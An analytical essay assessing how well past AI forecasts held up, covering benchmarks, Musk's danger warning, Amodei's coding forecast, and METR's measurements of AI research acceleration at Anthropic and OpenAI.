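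Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI forecasts, admits to a similar error in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how scores move when they are low. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent doubles the odds of success, as does a rise from 10 to about 18 per cent, but he had expected a score of 10 per cent to rise only to about 12. He forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

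The largest errors concerned mathematical research. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected a comparable achievement in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

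On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50 per cent time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast above that because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

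METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, or a working week. That is well above her January median and at the edge of her original range, which suggests that she was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's latest rate, although the newest models could still beat that rate. On present figures, her January forecast was too low by a factor of less than two, and her revised forecast was too high by a factor of more than two.

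Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, half of which she thought likely to come true by the end of 2026 and half unlikely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. Mathematics was far ahead of schedule, with several systems getting perfect marks at that year's Olympiad. Games were slightly ahead and video was on track. Nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party unaided, and a wedding for 100 guests was clearly still out of reach, which Cotra attributed to poor reliability and judgement. Overall, she thought AI was mastering new tasks 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

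### Radiologists, cars and code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-created AlexNet and by then also worked for Google, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as a miss. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

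His remark combined a forecast of how well programs would read scans with a forecast of how many radiologists hospitals would need. The staffing figures refute only the second. Radiologists also discuss results with other doctors and decide which scans to take, and a tool that speeds up reading can lead hospitals to order more scans.

Carmakers and technology companies made their forecasts about products they were building themselves.

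| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021 | Ford launched none, and its partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
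| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in each |

Brin's forecast was about three years early, which is fairly accurate for a new kind of transport. Musk was five years early about the first Tesla robotaxi and much further off about a million of them. He ran the company and could see its unpublished test results, but he also had a financial interest in selling its cars. These errors show that people with direct exposure to a technology can still get dates wrong, particularly when they gain from predicting early ones.

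On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code". People often leave out the "may" when they repeat this forecast. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

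Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, AI's starting share was low. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) applied a program trained to recognise AI-written code to 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. The Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* dates that share to the end of 2024. Nothing suggests that it had tripled by September 2025.

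If he meant Anthropic's code, the forecast was closer to correct. A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half the lines that went into the company's shared code, and around 90 per cent on a minority of teams. The estimate drew partly on private conversations with staff. Counting every throwaway script would have brought the company's total closer to 90 per cent. Amodei had by then told an interviewer that his forecast was "absolutely true" of Anthropic and of several companies it worked with. Asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, he replied that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

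Redwood thought AI would take nine to fifteen months to reach 90 per cent of code, instead of the three to six Amodei had forecast. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei was right about the direction but perhaps half a year too early. Redwood objected more to his reluctance to admit the error than to the error itself. It also warned that the share of code is a weak measure of usefulness, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The study of Python functions supports this, since developers' output had risen by an estimated 3.6 per cent when AI was writing 29 per cent of the functions.

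In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he had expected, give or take "a year or two". That is a wide margin when growth is exponential. At METR's latest rate, the length of task a model can complete grows tenfold a year, so a forecast that is off by one or two years is off by a factor of ten to a hundred.

### Musk's own deadline

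Musk's five-year and ten-year deadlines passed in November 2019 and November 2024. Whether his warning came true depends almost entirely on what counts as "something seriously dangerous".

Musk's forecast came true early only under a loose reading, which counts the March 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian. Musk had explicitly excluded narrow AI, and a car's driving software is narrow. A reading this loose also makes the forecast too easy to fulfill, since some fatal accident involving AI was nearly certain within ten years.

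The strict reading, which best fits the email's references to general intelligence, requires a disaster caused by a system with broad abilities. None had happened by either date. The five-year version was far from coming true, since in November 2019 the best language models could hardly keep a page of text coherent.

On a third reading, a dangerous *ability* is enough, even if nobody has used it. OpenAI grades its models on such abilities. When the ten-year limit passed, it rated the risk from its models as low for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously, and as medium for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. During 2025, it raised the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to high, which is the level for a model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Forecasters surveyed at the end of 2024 had given that rise a 30 per cent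 chance. By this standard Musk was about a year early, which would be good for a forecast made in 2014. But OpenAI wrote the scale nine years after the email, and choosing it now because it gives a close result would be unfair to anyone who doubted him.

Even on the strict reading, Musk's forecast didn't clearly fail, because he wrote of a *risk*, which can be real even if nothing happens. He also gave no probability. The tournament's question on the Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, named the event, the required result and the date, so everyone could agree in July 2025 that the result had been achieved. Scoring Musk's forecast the same way would require at least a threshold of harm, a definition of the systems that count and a probability. Without these, his forecast deserves neither credit nor much blame for the later date. The five-year date deserves more blame, because neither of the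 last two readings makes it look accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk, so success at predicting test scores wouldn't have helped identify who was better at forecasting that risk.

### Do insiders get scores too low and use too high?

A survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, tests both halves of the supposed pattern. At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was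 running.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
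| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On benchmarks, these forecasters had no consistent bias. They were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their worst error was underestimating AI revenue. The starting figure was out of date (the true one was about $6.4 billion), but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Cotra, who came third, overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue at $17 billion. She remarked that this was the reverse of what one would expect from conventional wisdom.

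Revenue has continued to surprise even people who expect a lot from AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team that includes a former OpenAI researcher, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65 per cent of the expected pace. Yet the scenario projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. The LEAP panel also underestimated AI use at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent.

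Overestimates of test scores are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 per cent. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on altered pictures, and forecasts on Metaculus's AI questions before 2022 leaned, if anything, slightly towards too much progress.

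The overestimates require AI to take over nearly all of something, and this matters more than their being about the real world. Hinton expected AI to replace a profession, Musk expected cars to drive anywhere, and Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code. The last part of such a job contains the rare cases, the legal responsibility and the customers who don't want to change. Revenue, by contrast, can grow fivefold while most of the economy makes no use of AI, because a small share of eager users is enough. For AI to go from writing 29 per cent of American code to 90 per cent, the odds that it wrote a given piece have to rise 22-fold, and Amodei's deadline allowed six months. The jump on MATH that exceeded forecasters' expectations in 2022 was smaller and slower, a 14-fold rise in the odds of a correct answer over about ten months.

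This account also holds for employment and economic growth, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect by now. It holds less well for politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents that write notes to themselves, and its estimate of the size of 2024's largest training run was about right. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. There was no trend line to extend for these two predictions, and neither came about as described.

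Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic over the eighteen months to October 2026, and suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to eighteen". Redwood's estimate of nine to fifteen months for Amodei's forecast fits that range. Musk's predictions about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists do not, so the correction may work only for software, or only for the period from which Todd derived it. AI Forecast Ledger reports a much worse record, with one of five settled forecasts correct, but it sets out to collect the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

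## Reports and measurements from inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems "are becoming exponentially more powerful". It also made a version of Musk's other claim: "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." To help remedy this, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), and how the company divides its computing power. These give outsiders some information about Anthropic, but none measures how powerful the systems are. The claim of exponential growth therefore needs other support, and "powerful", like "intelligence" in 2014, has no natural unit.

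AI companies and the evaluators they give access to have other evidence, including timed work, staff surveys, counts of code, logs of finished tasks and unreleased models' test scores. Depending on the measure, AI has slowed skilled people down slightly or made them twelve times faster.

### The 2025 programmer trial

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, most of whom had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each one. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used a code editor connected to Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

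*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so the slowdown may have been tiny, but a saving of 20 per cent is far outside that range. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for predictions had expected savings of nearly 40 per cent.

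The slowdown applies to programmers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. The finding that they misjudged the tools' effect probably applies more widely, because they had used the tools for many hours on their own work and still thought the tools had made them faster.

The slowdown was also puzzling because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes on METR's tests. To investigate, METR (2025) gave an agent based on that model some of the tasks from the trial. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed some of the solutions by hand and found none that a project could have merged into its shared code without further work. Somebody still has to read and correct such code, which can take longer than writing it. Newer agents do better, but in a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, project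 maintainers would still have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18 per cent for programmers returning from the first trial, with a range from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4 per cent less time, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include no effect, but some people reported the 18 per cent as a finding that AI now makes programmers faster.

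The larger problem was that some programmers and tasks had dropped out of the sample. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the trial required for half of their tasks, and METR had also lowered the pay, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial underestimates its benefit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

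Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a programmer takes two hours to finish a task on its own, but three hours to finish three tasks worked on at the same time. Each task then takes 50 per cent longer, but the programmer's output per hour doubles.

METR thought AI was likely helping programmers more by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

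The refusals show that programmers strongly believed AI had become very useful. They don't by themselves prove that it had, because the programmers in the first trial believed the same thing.

### Impressions and output at Anthropic

Measures of how much AI helps Anthropic differ by a factor of six.

| Measure | Date | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's impression of their own speed with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12× |
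| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8× |
| Staff's impression of their own productivity with Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4× |
| Pace of improvement on benchmarks | Since October 2025 | 1.9× |

The baselines differ too. The first three compare work done with AI to work done without it or before it. The last compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when its researchers already had some help from AI.

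The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Redwood Research had already questioned the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, which is what the figure would mean if taken literally.

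Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity, not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. If so, the staff were right that the effect is large, even if 12 is far too high.

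AI can also speed up employees' own work much more than it speeds up the company's progress. A research project might spend half its time on writing code and half on waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 54 per cent of the original time, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. The equal split is invented, but it shows that a twelvefold gain in coding speed and a twofold gain in progress could both be real. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Those experiments still need computing power, and many will fail.

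Anthropic has also published test results. Tom's Hardware reported that on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, which is about a ninefold rise in the odds of success. In another test, each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. The second result is about 17 times the first, but only on this one exercise. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

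Companies can also use staff impressions to argue that AI is not very capable. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered the survey weak evidence, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

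### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Over eleven weeks ending on 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

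The assessment's main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

On this scale, a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in task length, so a slope 1.9 times as steep cuts the doubling time almost in half. If measured in task length, Anthropic's progress was therefore faster than its earlier exponential trend, though one increase in slope doesn't show that the slope will keep getting steeper.

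The stated range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted about equally well. The choice of where the faster period begins also matters. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview release, reports that Anthropic's own trend gave 1.86 or 4.28, depending on that choice.

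When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration shrank to a much less striking 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it was, much as OpenAI's stalled pretraining made its recovery look dramatic. For AI as a whole, 1.4 seems the safer figure.

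METR's overall estimate, shared by most of the team, was that Anthropic's pace had doubled. This estimate was based on more than the index and applies only to well-specified tasks. The team guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this substantially uncertain. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 2 times. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

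After seeing internal compute figures that outsiders could only guess at, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Mythos Preview's jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that an unusually large training run might explain the jump, in which case progress would slow again.

Mowshowitz points out that the data no longer fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it, once unreleased internal models are included. Released models alone left that explanation open. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

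A group of informed outsiders raised its estimate after seeing the inside data. This is about the closest the record comes to a direct test of Musk's remark about exposure, and it supports him. But it involved only one group at one company, and Mowshowitz, who had no such access, says he was not surprised.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic publicly gave a lower estimate. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating.

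The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

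The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic had set a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

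Here Anthropic had a reason to state the lower number, and its public wording was less alarming than its private wording. People often suspect companies of exaggerating their progress to impress investors, but an outsider who automatically discounted Anthropic's public figure for that reason would have ended up further from METR's estimate.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that until June, agents in its research organisation had done less work than people, measured by running time. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

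These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not the results of that work. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such counts, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

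OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

OpenAI published a second set of data in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The subtitle refers to how unevenly AI performs on tasks that seem similarly hard to people. Agents now finished 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on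 inference software, which runs a finished model. Some researchers were by then using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day.

OpenAI had said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is consistent with the November figures only if "able to" means that the system sometimes succeeds. A system that finished fewer than half of the half-day tasks unaided would need a lot of supervision, but it might still be very useful if it cost little and could work on dozens of tasks at once.

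Google reaches the most cautious conclusion. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google may be behind Anthropic in using AI, or it may be applying a stricter standard, since individual steps could speed up substantially without producing a "significant" acceleration "end-to-end".

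### Naam's argument

The OpenAI figures do not fit well with the public time-horizon trend. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about a working week. In OpenAI's figures, its agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks a tenth to a twentieth as long.

Ramez Naam based his November 2026 essay on this discrepancy, using the stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He estimated horizons for real work from OpenAI's and Google's internal data, then converted the models' ECI scores into expected horizons on METR's tests. For the same models, the expected horizon was 33 times the one he estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* implied ratios of 111 and 114.

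His largest ratios compare the companies' internal work with the best models available on 1 September. The ECI conversion gives those models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the larger pair also includes the gap between the companies' models and the frontier, a factor of about four.

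Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark. He says the forecasters did their best when no such data existed. Epoch AI found something similar that month when it tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

A constant gap, even a 33-fold one, would not change the doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts, so the gap is widening.

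This growth comparison is weaker than the comparison of levels. METR gives every model the same tasks, while researchers change what they delegate as the agents improve. OpenAI had noted in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. If they delegate only the easy two-hour tasks at first and add difficult ones later, success on two-hour tasks can stay flat even as the agents improve. Four months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate. Showing that growth on real work is slower would require repeating a fixed sample of real tasks with each new model.

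### Three replies to Naam

Naam records three objections in an addendum, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The 26.7 hours were converted from index points, not measured on METR's tasks, and the conversion assumes that the relation between points and hours holds at lengths where METR has few tasks. A small error in points becomes a large error in hours. But an error of this kind would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and the rough comparison at 50 per cent, which doesn't use the ECI, still leaves a factor of ten or more.

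Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do. That could matter for the 133-fold ratio, but it can't explain the 33-fold one, which compares OpenAI's models only with each other. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully test this objection because the company has not released comparable data.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious for Naam's chosen standard. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, for example because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. Take the invented model from the section on task length, which has a 50 per cent horizon of 64 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 13. Suppose 15 per cent of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80 per cent of all tasks, the model must now succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones, which it does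 only for tasks of up to 2.6 minutes. The same model's 80 per cent horizon has therefore fallen fivefold, while its 50 per cent horizon has fallen only from 64 to 42 minutes.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks possible | 64 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 15% of tasks impossible | 42 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

An agent that randomly fails at 15 per cent of tasks, however short, would produce the same numbers. We can't tell from success rates alone whether tasks failed because the agent was unreliable or because the requests were unreasonable, and the two explanations have opposite implications for how good the agents are. OpenAI could find out which is right by having people attempt a sample of the failed tasks. Until then, the 50 per cent horizon is the better basis for comparison. It still shows a wide gap between tests and real work, though a smaller one than Naam's headline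 ratios suggest.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The assessment quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say where redactions mattered.

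Whether progress is exponential depends most on the bottlenecks, because they determine whether the faster pace can last. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain which was right. Readers can't see that evidence to interpret it themselves.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the redacted material is commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon, and praises OpenAI for publishing more. Both positions are reasonable, because a method that speeds up research would be valuable to competitors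 and the public has an interest in knowing that such a method exists.

METR's independence also has limits. It runs on donations and accepts no fees, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it depends on companies for access, and it notes that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check was similar to one of the three measurements Anthropic had offered the public.

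Outsiders can't see OpenAI's tasks, its classifier's mistakes, or the sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In September, the company excluded all of those uncertain sessions from its success rates. The published rates are too high if uncertain sessions are more often failures, but they could be too low if researchers leave a session once they have what they need.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams, which would let one group check another's reading of the evidence. For now, even METR has relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models, because it did not ask for or receive permission to test them. Once a model is public, anyone can test it, but the date Anthropic's staff began using it will still come from Anthropic. The measured rate of progress depends on that date as much as on the score.

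## How much weight an insider's report deserves

Outsiders have to take some facts about AI companies on trust. Ignoring insiders' reports would waste information, but insiders may be mistaken or have something to sell. How far to discount a report depends on what the insider can see that others can't, and on what might distort the insider's judgement.

### What early sight is worth

An insider's most obvious advantage is seeing results earlier. DeepMind's staff could know that AlphaGo had beaten a professional three months before the public did. How much such a lead matters depends on the growth rate. If a quantity doubles every two years, someone three months ahead sees a value only 9 per cent above the public one. If it doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest doubling time for task length, the value is 78 per cent higher.

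But a lead of this kind shows the current level, not the growth rate. Suppose a laboratory publishes every result three months late. The public curve is then the laboratory's curve moved three months to the right, with the same doubling time, so an outsider can measure the growth rate as well as an employee can. The employee has an advantage only when the growth rate changes, which the public sees three months later, or when the delay itself changes. If the laboratory cuts its delay from nine months to three over a year, the public sees eighteen months of progress in twelve, and growth looks one and a half times as fast as it is. METR avoided this error at Anthropic by dating each model from when most employees could use it.

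Insiders also know about the causes of progress. The game researchers who discussed computer Go in 2015 didn't know how much effort Google was putting into it. Budgets, hiring plans and abandoned experiments can show whether a trend is about to change, which a chart of past results can't. This makes inside knowledge more valuable for judging whether growth will continue than whether it has been exponential so far.

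### Misjudging exponential growth

Outsiders may also misread the results they can see because of *exponential growth bias*, which the economists Stango and Zinman defined as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The definition also appears in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

Wagenaar and Sagaria measured the bias in 1975 by asking people to continue a growing series by intuition. If each step really multiplies the quantity by e^b, the answers look as though people had multiplied by

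*α · e^(βb)*

Here *α* is usually close to 1, and *β* is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975, which should reach 22,026 in 1980. With *α* at 1, someone with a *β* of 0.20 would say about 400, and someone with 0.04 would say about 180.

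Timmers and Wagenaar then gave students in Utrecht falling series instead of rising ones. The best quarter predicted correctly, and the median *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Most of the decline in a falling series has already happened in the numbers people have seen, and the series can't go below zero. If the result carries over to AI, outsiders should find falling error rates or costs easier to extrapolate intuitively than rising task lengths, although both can describe the same progress.

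Insiders are not immune to this bias, which appears even in people with advanced training in mathematics. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that a longer record doesn't help much either. An employee who has seen more points on the same curve may therefore be no better at guessing where it leads. An employee who has already seen the next point does have an advantage, because there is less left to guess.

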